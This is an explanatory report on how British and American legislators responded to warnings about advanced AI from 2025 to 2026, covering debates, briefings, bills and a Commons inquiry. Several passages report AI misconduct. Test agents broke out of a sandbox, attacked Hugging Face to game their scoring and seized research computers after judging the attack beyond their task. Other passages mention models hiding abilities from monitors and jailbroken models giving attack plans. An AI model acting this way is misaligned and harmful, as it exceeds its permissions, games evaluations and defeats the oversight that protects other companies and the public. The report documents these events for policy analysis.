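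The briefings probably did less to change what the speakers already believed. Fairfax said he had first spoken about the subject as a peer in his twenties. Peers also had other sources, including a House of Lords Library briefing that opened with the MI5 warning and a briefing from a professional body for engineers.

The campaign did not persuade everyone, and only Fairfax and Goldsmith asked for a ban. Baroness Bennett, a Green, thought there was a lot of hype about human-level AI and preferred to talk about power cuts and failing data networks. Baroness Kidron, an independent, worried that Britain could not inspect or leave the American systems it depended on. She said AI would evade control because "we have designed systems in which no one is responsible", not because it suddenly became clever.

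Several peers raised both present harms and catastrophic risk. Foster discussed talking teddy bears and young people who had killed themselves after forming attachments to chatbots, then Hinton's fear of machines cleverer than people. Cass shared Foster's concern about children but said she was "even more worried" about superintelligence. Neither presented the two concerns as competing.

Three weeks later Lord Hunt, a Labour peer who also thanked ControlAI, asked the government to propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. In the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), the ten speakers besides the minister split evenly. Hunt, Foster, Lord Strasburger, Lord Clement-Jones and the Bishop of Hereford favoured a moratorium or prohibition. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president, and Lord Tarassenko called it unenforceable.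 Lord Patel said moratoriums do not work, and Lord Stevenson hoped the government had no plan to suppress the technology.

Lord Markham, a Conservative, granted that a risk of 10% or so was "pretty significant". But he feared that a one-sided moratorium would let North Korea or al-Qaeda build superintelligence first, since he thought it would be easier to build and hide than a nuclear weapon. Hunt, however, had asked for an international agreement. The most capable models also need huge data centres full of scarce chips, as Goldsmith had pointed out, which makes them harder to hide than Markham allowed. His doubt that every country would comply was better founded. In private, parliamentarians had mostly questioned whether the danger was real, but almost nobody did so in this debate, which was about remedies.

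Clement-Jones had chaired the Lords committee that in 2018 called the real risks of AI "far more mundane" than people feared. Now he said that no method existed to control systems smarter than people, and that many experts expected such systems within five to ten years. He is the clearest case of a parliamentarian publicly changing position, but he gave several reasons, including Yoshua Bengio's warnings and a cyber-espionage campaign, detected in September 2025, in which attackers used Anthropic's AI. He had also signed an international appeal for limits on AI, so ControlAI was one influence among several.

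He supported his case with the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, saying that every country had signed it within two years. It took effect within two years, but not every country had ratified it until 2009. An opposing witness might have corrected him in a committee, though Canadian witnesses also made mistakes that nobody corrected.

Peers took up one proposal that did not come from ControlAI. Baroness Harding, a Conservative, recalled the Warnock committee of 1982–84, which recommended that scientists not experiment on human embryos older than 14 days. At the time, laboratories could keep embryos alive for only about two days. She wanted a similar inquiry into what AI ought to do, and by the end of January Hunt, Tarassenko and Clement-Jones had praised the idea. The proposal had a British precedent and gave the government an obvious first step.

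Ministers did not offer a moratorium or a bill. Lord Leong told the first debate that most AI should be regulated at the point of use. Clement-Jones asked whether this would let developers of general AI escape regulation, and Leong replied that the government was still working out at which level to regulate. In February, Baroness Berger asked when superintelligence would arrive, and Leong said that some experts thought AI could exceed human abilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

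### From a statement to a bill

The Labour MP Alex Sobel took up the campaign in the Commons. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), he urged the government to make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal. He and ControlAI also proposed an amendment to a cyber-security bill that would let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* reports support from more than ten MPs, far fewer than had signed the statement, although peers could not back the amendment.

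On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The draft defines superintelligence by a system's ability to damage national security by overcoming or getting round the people in authority, rather than by a measure of intelligence. That ability is close to what campaigners fear, but it is hard to test for before a system is built, so the bill would also provide for monitoring and restricting precursors. Breaking the ban would be a crime, and the government would have to seek a worldwide ban. Backbench bills of this kind very rarely become law.

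Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to pursue a treaty. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) lists 15 former ministers among them, as well as Goldsmith, Foster and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The government said the bill was not the right approach. It had already announced its opposition on the day Sobel introduced the bill, so Labour members who signed the letter were publicly disagreeing with their own ministers, which signing ControlAI's campaign statement had not required. The letter is therefore better evidence of conviction than the statement, although former ministers have less to lose by disagreeing than serving ones.

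The letter cannot be credited entirely to the briefings. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a security test and into Hugging Face. The House of Commons science committee's letter of 4 September to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), begins with that incident. Sobel had called for a ban seven months before the incident, but some of the other signatories may have signed because of it.

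*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. A month later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was still struggling to agree on which risks the rules should address. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI could develop faster than people can control it (PoliticsHome, *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It*, 2026). He was now voicing the campaign's concern, but his government had not accepted its remedy.

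### The earlier meetings in Washington

Earlier meetings in Washington produced as much goodwill but fewer commitments. In May and June 2023 a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, who writes under the name Orpheus, had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus and hath describe staffers as grateful, curious and much less sceptical than Orpheus had expected. Many seemed worried about extinction but did not plan to work on it, and were glad someone else was thinking about it. About 10% of the offices were considering legislation on AI, and Orpheus counted about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction and could help move a bill.

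Orpheus's four out of 50 to 70 (6–8%) is not directly comparable with García Martínez's one in three, because Orpheus counted committed allies and she counted signatures. Staffers also cannot take a public position for the politician they work for, and Orpheus had no statement for members of Congress to sign. A fairer British equivalent of the four staffers would be the few parliamentarians who led debates or introduced legislation, such as Fairfax, Hunt and Sobel.

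Orpheus helped draft the 2023 extinction statement and later cited it in meetings, but listed loss of control among other dangers and seldom stressed it. Looking back, Orpheus would have emphasised it more. García Martínez put extinction first and got signatures, which gives some support to that view, though she was speaking to different people in a different country after two more years of AI progress.

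Staffers in Washington often asked Orpheus for draft legislation, and Orpheus regretted not having brought any. In Britain, ControlAI had a bill ready for Sobel to introduce, but a backbencher would still need government support and parliamentary time to pass it.

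## Demonstrations and the Hugging Face break-in in Congress in 2026

The congressional staff Orpheus briefed in 2023 were mostly sympathetic to warnings about extinction but had no plans to act on them. By 2026 members of Congress had more than warnings to consider. In April researchers showed them AI models that would plan a terrorist attack on request. In July OpenAI disclosed that its own agents, AI systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later House members of both parties introduced two bills on the most powerful models. But nearly everyone behind that summer's proposals had been working on them, or on something similar, before the break-in.

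### The April roundtable

On 16 April a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics. Nine days earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company offered it only to selected customers. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, covers eight members, whose concerns had little in common.

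James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, was alarmed that federal workers might be putting sensitive data into chatbots. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked about fake pornographic images of real people. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, raised energy use and the role of AI in the war with Iran. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared a kind of loss of control that few campaigners would cite, in which a model might stop American forces from using lethal force because it judged the act immoral.

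Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel thought the country "might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded the think tank that had argued against doomsday scenarios at Senator Schumer's forum, said, "I don't think it's going to kill us," and added that the government should seriously fund safety research. Mark Beall, who had warned the House China committee in 2025 about losing control of superintelligence, said the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress did not act on national security.

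The headline on Min's page mentions "fears of 'destruction'", but only one of the eight, Crane, asked about destruction. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, came closest to the subject among the others, saying that without guardrails "the house is on fire" in ten years. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

### What members saw in closed briefings

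Six days later the House Homeland Security Committee invited all House members to a closed briefing by a government-backed counterterrorism research centre. Members typed questions into "jailbroken" models, which lack the safeguards that make a chatbot refuse dangerous requests. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026), the researchers had asked an ordinary model and a jailbroken one to plan an attack on Washington's celebrations of the country's 250th anniversary. The ordinary model refused, and the jailbroken one gave step-by-step instructions. Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the committee, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds.

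August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called what he had seen "very scary". Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reported that members said the briefing gave them new urgency about regulating AI. In 2025 members had to rely on Jack Clark's description of Anthropic's blackmail test. At this briefing they chose the questions themselves, and Garbarino chose one about a danger to people like him.

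The demonstration proved less than the reactions suggest. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, said the models had answered a question about making a nuclear bomb, but an answer can be wrong or repeat what is already in a library. Members would have needed to know how much the models added to what a terrorist could find without them, which Anthropic had tried to measure for biological weapons in 2023. The demonstration also showed the danger of misuse by people, not loss of control.

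Pfluger's remedy did not fit the problem either, because he wanted guardrails attached to AI and somebody had already removed them from these models. Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chairs the committee's cyber-security subcommittee, pointed out that most of the tools were easy to get off the shelf. Rules about what OpenAI or Anthropic may sell would do little about models that people have already downloaded.

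In May, Anthropic gave the same committee a live demonstration of Mythos. CyberScoop quoted an aide who attended and concluded that federal agencies urgently needed access to the best American models to find and patch flaws before enemies exploited them. Demonstrating a dangerous ability can therefore make the audience want more of the technology.

Ogles's subcommittee held a public hearing on 4 June. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) lists witnesses from Google, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) and a software security company, as well as a policy analyst. The House Homeland Security Committee's own summary, *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026), emphasised Chinese attempts to copy American models and the need to stay ahead. In April, Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the chair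 of the House China committee, had launched a joint investigation into Chinese models.

### The letter of 35 members

On 13 May, 19 House Republicans and 16 House Democrats wrote to the White House's National Cyber Director about Mythos. In their letter (Rep. Latta's office, 2026), they repeated Anthropic's report that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% of the flaws were unpatched when Anthropic announced the findings.

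The members made seven requests, mostly for plans to receive, check and fix such flaws faster than attackers could use them. One request was for a process to detect when models suddenly become better at hacking, at helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or at AI research, including the development of successor models. The last of these abilities was the red line that Beall had described to Nathaniel Moran in 2025, and Moran signed the letter. So did Jim Baird, who in 2019 had described advances in AI as "artificial narrow intelligence" and was now warning about what general-purpose models might soon do.

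The members asked for federal agencies to be ready "regardless of how quickly one expects AI capabilities to advance", which even a member who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could sign. They did not mention extinction or AI escaping human control. Mythos had raised a specific problem that they could refer to a particular official, and they asked for a voluntary scheme to give trusted defenders early access to models.

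### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran tens of thousands of agents with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, many of them stuck on such tasks, discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

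Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably beyond their task, then continued. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they obtained a limited amount of private data and that agents also took control of some of OpenAI's own research computers. The agents gained nothing from this, because the check they were trying to get around did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test.

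Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. The company called the incident a "warning shot". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop.

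The break-in was the first evidence legislators had of AI agents attacking a real company in an unstaged incident, without any person telling them to. It fits the argument Malo Bourgon had made to the Canadian ethics committee, that a system pursuing almost any goal has reason to gather resources and get round restrictions. It does not show that the agents were hostile to people or could have resisted a determined effort to stop them.

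METR's account also has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, and they said these tools were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published.

### The two House bills

Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing. They would have to be able to suspend or shut down those systems, and they would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. The company could appeal but would have to comply in the meantime, and defying the order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

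Under the bill, an incident could be unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, an AI system hiding its abilities from a monitor, or a system pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Each must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face attack began inside a structured test. The government could argue that it stopped being a test once the agents reached another company's computers, but OpenAI could have replied that the attack began in one. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, nevertheless presented the bill as a response to the break-in. The bill's text is stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the sponsors had drafted the exclusion before they knew what had happened.

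Three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, introduced the other bill, the FRONTIER Act, the same day. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, lists published descriptions of models, plans for managing risk, independent audits and incident reports among the bill's requirements, which grow with the size of the developer. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department would accredit the auditors. Whitford's *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* (2026) reports that Commerce could also issue emergency orders suspending a model's deployment.

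Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the break-in as "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire". But the six sponsors had already published a draft on 4 June that included independent audits, as PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* reported. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* connected the draft to an Illinois bill that required audits and to an executive order by President Trump on the security risks of powerful models. Companies also wanted one national standard instead of differing state laws, so the bill had supporters who were not worried about catastrophe. The bill was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

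### Hawley's questions and the proposed ban

In early September, Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI through the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, which he chairs. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that he asked Sam Altman to answer 16 questions by 1 October and called the company's handling of the test "reckless". He also demanded internal documents and complained that OpenAI had redacted important details from its report.

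Hawley also cited warnings from AI researchers. That week Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had publicly resigned, saying that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hawley wrote that three Anthropic researchers had put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. According to Common Dreams, Evan Hubinger gave that figure, while Coxon and Samuel Marks warned of extinction without giving a figure.

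In 2023 Hawley heard scientists warn about superhuman AI and asked about corporate power. In 2026 he quoted odds of extinction in an official letter, but he kept his earlier concerns. CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* quotes him asking, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" In a letter to Altman on 9 September, Blumenthal argued for the Evaluation Act, the bill to test advanced AI that he and Hawley had introduced a year earlier (Sen. Blumenthal's office, 2026).

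Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, went much further. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office on 3 September, announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements against superintelligence. The bill has not become law.

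*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) defines superintelligence more broadly than its name suggests. The definition includes any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most researchers would call that general AI. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model, Astra, that the company's president said might qualify, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The ban might therefore apply to a product already on sale. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity", which is closer to the definition in Alex Sobel's British bill.

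### Ted Lieu, 2023 to 2026

Lieu's record allows a closer test of what moved a legislator, because he has explained his position several times. In January 2023 he wrote that he was "freaked out by AI, specifically AI that is left unchecked and unregulated". His examples were self-driving vehicles and facial recognition (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2023). ChatGPT wrote the darker opening of *I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out* (Lieu, 2023), in which autonomous weapons roam the streets. His main legislative answer was a national commission to study regulation (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Calling for responsible use of AI*). He also co-sponsored a bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons by itself (Selvin, 2023, *Congressman Ted Lieu*). In May 2023 he signed the extinction statement.

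By 2024 Lieu was co-chairing the House task force on AI and sounded more cautious. "Okay, maybe we should be scared," he told a reporter about frontier models, but before legislating he wanted someone to specify "the threat or the harm that we're trying to stop". The reporter's article attributed the cooler mood in Congress to lobbying by IBM, Meta and others. Lobbying may be part of the explanation, but Lieu did not deny the danger. The statement he had signed proposed no policy, so he could support it and still want something more definite before writing a bill.

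In July 2026, Rep. Ted Lieu warned that powerful AI could "go rogue" and might resist people who tried to intervene. His office said the danger was "no longer theoretical". It cited the Hugging Face break-in and an earlier episode in which the Commerce Department had "awkwardly" used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. The government had wanted to stop the models but had no law designed for that purpose. On 6 August, in his office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu gave continuing hacks by AI models as the reason to pass his bill that year.

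The simplest reading is that he kept the same standard and the evidence eventually met it. In 2024 he had asked for an example of harm, and two years later he could name one. The break-in cannot have been the first evidence to satisfy him, because his bill was already drafted. Mythos is more likely, since he had signed the May letter about it. The harms he now described were hacking and systems that ignore instructions. He did not use the word "extinction" when he announced the bill, although a supporter from ControlAI did.

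### Whether the break-in changed minds

Other sponsors had also taken a public step before July.

| Response to the break-in | Earlier step by a sponsor |
|---|---|
| Kill Switch Act, 23 July | Moran's bill on reporting AI incidents, June |
| FRONTIER Act, 23 July | Published draft, 4 June |
| Hawley's investigation, September | Evaluation Act, September 2025 |
| Ban on superintelligence, September | Sanders's bill to halt new data centres, March |

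Sanders had said in March that the halt was needed "to ensure the safety of humanity", according to his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had proposed compulsory government testing of powerful models shortly before OpenAI's disclosure, Reuters reported. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described lawmakers as already on edge about the hacking abilities of frontier models. For these members, the break-in was mostly an opportunity to act, because they could cite an actual event instead of a forecast and their colleagues were more likely to listen.

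Some legislators did change position. In 2025 Moran had asked for a red line that China must not cross, and in 2026 he proposed binding controls on American companies. His shift had begun before the break-in, as his June bill shows. Casar changed his position afterwards. In an August letter published by Rep. Casar's office (2026), he called for hearings, an investigation and federal guardrails, and within weeks he was sponsoring a ban. The incident probably influenced him, though Sanders, a more prominent ally who already wanted a pause, may have influenced him as much.

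The best place to look for changed beliefs is among members who had shown little concern, and the Senate Commerce Committee is a good test. Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) describes a hearing that one of its subcommittees held on 3 March, called "Less Hype, More Help". Three of the four witnesses came from companies. Brittany Ng of Siemens said industrial AI had halved machine downtime, and Demetri Giannikopoulos of Rad AI said AI was already catching life-threatening conditions that doctors might miss. The fourth witness, Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, was less optimistic, but his complaint was that the government spent too little on AI research. The chair, Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, warned about China.

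That hearing took place before Mythos and the break-in, so it shows only the committee's position before those events. By September, according to a critic quoted by Common Dreams, the committee had scheduled no AI hearings for the next four months and was prioritizing a bill on college sports. That period included an election, when Congress meets less often, but the break-in had evidently not changed the committee's schedule.

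Its chair, Ted Cruz, was meanwhile negotiating an AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader, John Thune, according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. In 2025 Cruz had invited Altman to condemn prior approval of AI models, so his part in the talks is stronger evidence of a shift than any bill by Lieu or Sanders. He may also have wanted a national law that would override state ones, and OpenAI was by then lobbying Congress for mandatory safety rules. People familiar with the talks said the main reason for them was Coxon's resignation, seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

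## The UK business committee's inquiry of 2026

The Commons Business and Trade Committee, chaired by Labour's Liam Byrne, had been examining since March how AI could help firms and workers when it learned of the Hugging Face break-in. In a report published on 18 November, the committee identified ten gaps in Britain's protection against dangerous AI and included loss of control among the risks.

### An inquiry about growth

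The transcript of the Business and Trade Committee's 14 April session, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), begins with Sarah Edwards, the Labour MP in the chair, asking where Britain stood in the "frontier AI race". Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, disliked the metaphor because a race has one winner and he believed it would not be Britain. He thought talk of a race distracted ministers from small firms, hospitals and schools.

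Dame Wendy Hall, who had testified beside Nick Bostrom in 2017, was scornful about Anthropic's announcement the week before that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release. She said AI companies "cry wolf all the time" and that OpenAI had made the same claim about a model in 2019. But she still thought new models could do harm. Companies could release anything they liked to the public, which she compared to "an experiment that we cannot undo". She wanted Britain to lead in AI assurance, which means testing products before release, and believed there was time to develop the tests.

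Three of the 22 questions to Lawrence and Hall were about the safety of the models. Justin Madders, a Labour member, asked what risks untested releases posed. Alison Griffiths, a Conservative, asked how to decide "what is allowed out into the world and what is not". Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat, said there were "some big risks out there" and doubted that the government was serious enough about them. Hall's answer to him was mostly about support for the United Nations and a right to know when a voice or video is artificial.

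The inquiry then went back to investment, start-ups and small businesses. Three ministers made up its final panel, on 8 July. According to the Business and Trade Committee, Byrne's first eight questions covered the government's theory of growth, dependence on the United States, and the special zones where ministers speed up data centre construction. His worry about American AI was that Britain might be unable to buy it, since Washington had recently delayed British access to some advanced models. John Cooper, a Conservative, called AI "a good servant and a bad master" and asked how the government could be bold without being reckless. On 21 July, OpenAI said that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

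### What changed before the October witnesses spoke

The science committee was quicker to take up the break-in. On 4 September its chair, Dame Chi Onwurah, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. In the letter, published by the House of Commons, she asked what the incident implied for Britain's safety framework, whether companies had to report such events, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She also asked how Matt Clifford could remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, while taking a lobbying job at Anthropic. Clifford was the government adviser whose forecast of models able to kill "many humans" the committee had quoted in 2023. In her four questions on safety, Onwurah asked for information and did not say what the law should be.

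The business committee's remit had meanwhile grown. By September the government had a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and the committee that scrutinises it had taken the same name. AI safety was now much closer to the committee's ordinary work than it had been in April, and this would have drawn its attention to the subject even if the summer had been quiet.

In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. A few days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development and outside auditors. IBTimes UK's *Altman Matches Anthropic's AI Auditor Pledge While Musk Offers Three-Word Slowdown Backing* (2026) reported that Sam Altman and Elon Musk had backed him. On 16 September Byrne wrote to Narayan about regulation. Narayan's reply (2026) shows that Byrne already planned a hearing on trust and AI security.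 Narayan also wrote that the government was considering "the full range of potential interventions".

On 18 September Byrne was still focused on the economy, warning that Britain must not repeat with AI wealth the mistakes it made with North Sea oil, according to Politics Home's *Senior Labour MP Says UK Must Not Repeat North Sea Oil Mistakes* (2026). Four days later his committee published its letters inviting Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to testify. It presented the session as part of its work on economic strategy, but proposed questions about safety. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists questions on whether the law should require safety testing before release, what would prevent a race to the bottom between companies or countries, and whether firms would accept a duty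 to report deception, unauthorised replication and "evidence that human control may be failing".

Those questions are the baseline for judging what, if anything, the October witnesses changed. The committee had moved from sovereignty and small firms to loss of control in under eleven weeks, and had published no evidence session on loss of control in that time.

### The session of 13 October

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard three panels in one afternoon, an hour apart, in the order listed in *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026).

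| Time | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| 2pm | Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project; Aengus Lynch, AI researcher; Steven Adler, Guidelight AI Standards; Geoffrey Irving, Resolution |
| 3pm | Lord Booth-Smith, Anthropic; Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI; Owen Larter, Google DeepMind; Rob Sherman, Meta |
| 4pm | Henry De Zoete, AI Security Institute; Cat Little, Cabinet Office; Alexandra Jones, the business and science department |

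Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told MPs that risk tolerance "across the industry is catastrophically high". Koopman (2026), in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*, quotes him saying he resigned because he came to believe OpenAI would not behave responsibly with superintelligence. He also said he had felt pressure to "mince my words a bit" in public, and that the company had stopped some research and forecasts from being published.

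Kokotajlo's claims about blocked publications are more useful to a committee than his judgement of the industry's risk tolerance, because the committee can ask the company whether the claims are true. His judgement is well informed, but it is an opinion, and MPs could have read it a fortnight earlier. On 30 September he had given a US Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley much the same account of why he left. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) also forecasts about a 50% chance that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028.

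Adler, who had testified in Canada in January, said that OpenAI staff resisted calling the technology dangerous. He told MPs that "unfortunately, the reality of the technology" did not depend on the word. His evidence was nearly two years old, since he had left in late 2024, and he granted that the culture might have changed. Koopman also reports that MPs heard of an Anthropic employee who had considered a 5% chance of AI plotting against humanity. Legislators can learn little from a second-hand figure like that without knowing the employee's reasons, or at least which systems and years it refers to.

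By the committee's account, MPs put this evidence to the four companies straight away and asked how the companies worked with the AI Security Institute. This was better than the arrangement in Ottawa, where the ethics committee heard from Adler but nobody from OpenAI appeared with or after him, or in Washington in 2025, where the chatbot companies sent nobody to answer the parents. Its weakness was that three of the four company witnesses had "policy" in their job titles, and a head of policy may not know what engineers saw in a test.

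In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne described "disarray among the tech giants" at the afternoon's session over which rules were needed. He also said officials had admitted that ministers had not yet decided what to do about AI safety, or by when. As a chair who wants new rules, Byrne has some reason to stress disorder, but the officials' admission agrees with Narayan's letter three weeks earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had both offered in September to let in outside evaluators, so they had accepted the principle of independent checks before the session. Parliament still had to decide whether the law should compel such checks, including at companies that had offered nothing.

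### The ten gaps

MPs agreed their report four weeks after the hearing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) is organised around ten gaps in British law and practice, most of which had been discussed for some time.

| Gap | Where it had come up before 13 October |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm and risk | Griffiths's question in April |
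| No legal power to gain access to models | The science committee's 2024 report |
| No independent check on companies' safety claims | The committee's September questions |
| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | The Hugging Face break-in |
| No safety evidence required before release | Hall's evidence in April, the September questions |
| No duty to report incidents | Onwurah's letter, the September questions |
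| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Alex Sobel's proposed emergency powers |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Both committees' 2024 reports, on open models |
| Poor liability and redress | The human rights committee's report |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Helen Toner's evidence to the US Senate in 2024 |

The last gap is the most likely to reflect the former employees' evidence. The questions the committee published in September did not mention it, and Kokotajlo and Adler gave first-hand accounts of pressure to keep quiet. But the committee had been interested in insiders beforehand. Koopman (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning*, reported in mid-September that it had invited Coxon, though he was not on the final list.

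The fourth gap departs more clearly from earlier British inquiries, which had concentrated on what companies release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any release, so a rule that applied only from release would not have covered them. The committee acknowledges, however, that American and Chinese firms make most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. Parliament could regulate what Google DeepMind does in London, but it has little power over tests on OpenAI's computers in America, where the incident began.

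The first gap has to be closed before the third or the seventh, because independent testers and ministers deciding whether to halt a product both need to know what level of risk is too high. The fifth is hard to close because, as David Krueger explained in Canada, tests cannot yet prove a system safe. A standard lax enough to allow for this might let companies submit whatever evidence they had.

### Safety as a condition of growth

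The committee argues that AI can make Britain richer, but only if businesses and public services across the country use it. It says they will not use what they do not trust, and that recent incidents have damaged trust. It mentions agents that broke out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. It expects safety rules to restore trust and so speed up adoption.

To show what is at stake, the committee takes an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to the growth of labour productivity. It converts this into up to £38 billion of extra output each year and an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Those are the results for the top of the range. The bottom can be worked out from them:

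- extra output each year: £38 billion × 0.4/1.3 ≈ £12 billion
- extra growth over ten years: 1.013¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 13.8% at the top, 1.004¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 4.1% at the bottom
- larger economy after ten years: £400 billion × 4.1/13.8 ≈ £120 billion

Either way, the sums measure what AI might add, not how much of that depends on safety rules. The committee's evidence from the summer is mixed on that question. In July the business minister Blair McDougall told MPs that firms' use of AI was widespread but shallow, and that there was "also a trust issue". In the same exchange, though, Cooper described a household-name company that had asked Newcastle University to "give us AI" without knowing what it wanted, and McDougall agreed that the landscape was confusing. A safety law would not give firms like that one the plan they lack. A shopkeeper choosing stock-control software may also care little about how OpenAI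 contains its research agents.

The growth argument for rules is still politically useful. A member who thinks loss of control is far-fetched can vote for incident reporting because customers want reassurance, and a committee appointed to promote business can recommend regulation without seeming to abandon that purpose. But the argument makes the case for safety depend on public opinion. If people came to trust AI for poor reasons, such as effective advertising, the argument would no longer hold, even though the danger remained.

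The report also uses Hall's April evidence to link safety with growth, citing her answers to Madders in its footnotes to support the idea that Britain could export AI assurance. The committee took up this proposal but not her view of the timing. Hall thought that the companies were raising false alarms and that there was time, whereas the report warns that AI is advancing "faster than our ability to manage its risks".

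### Loss of control beside other harms
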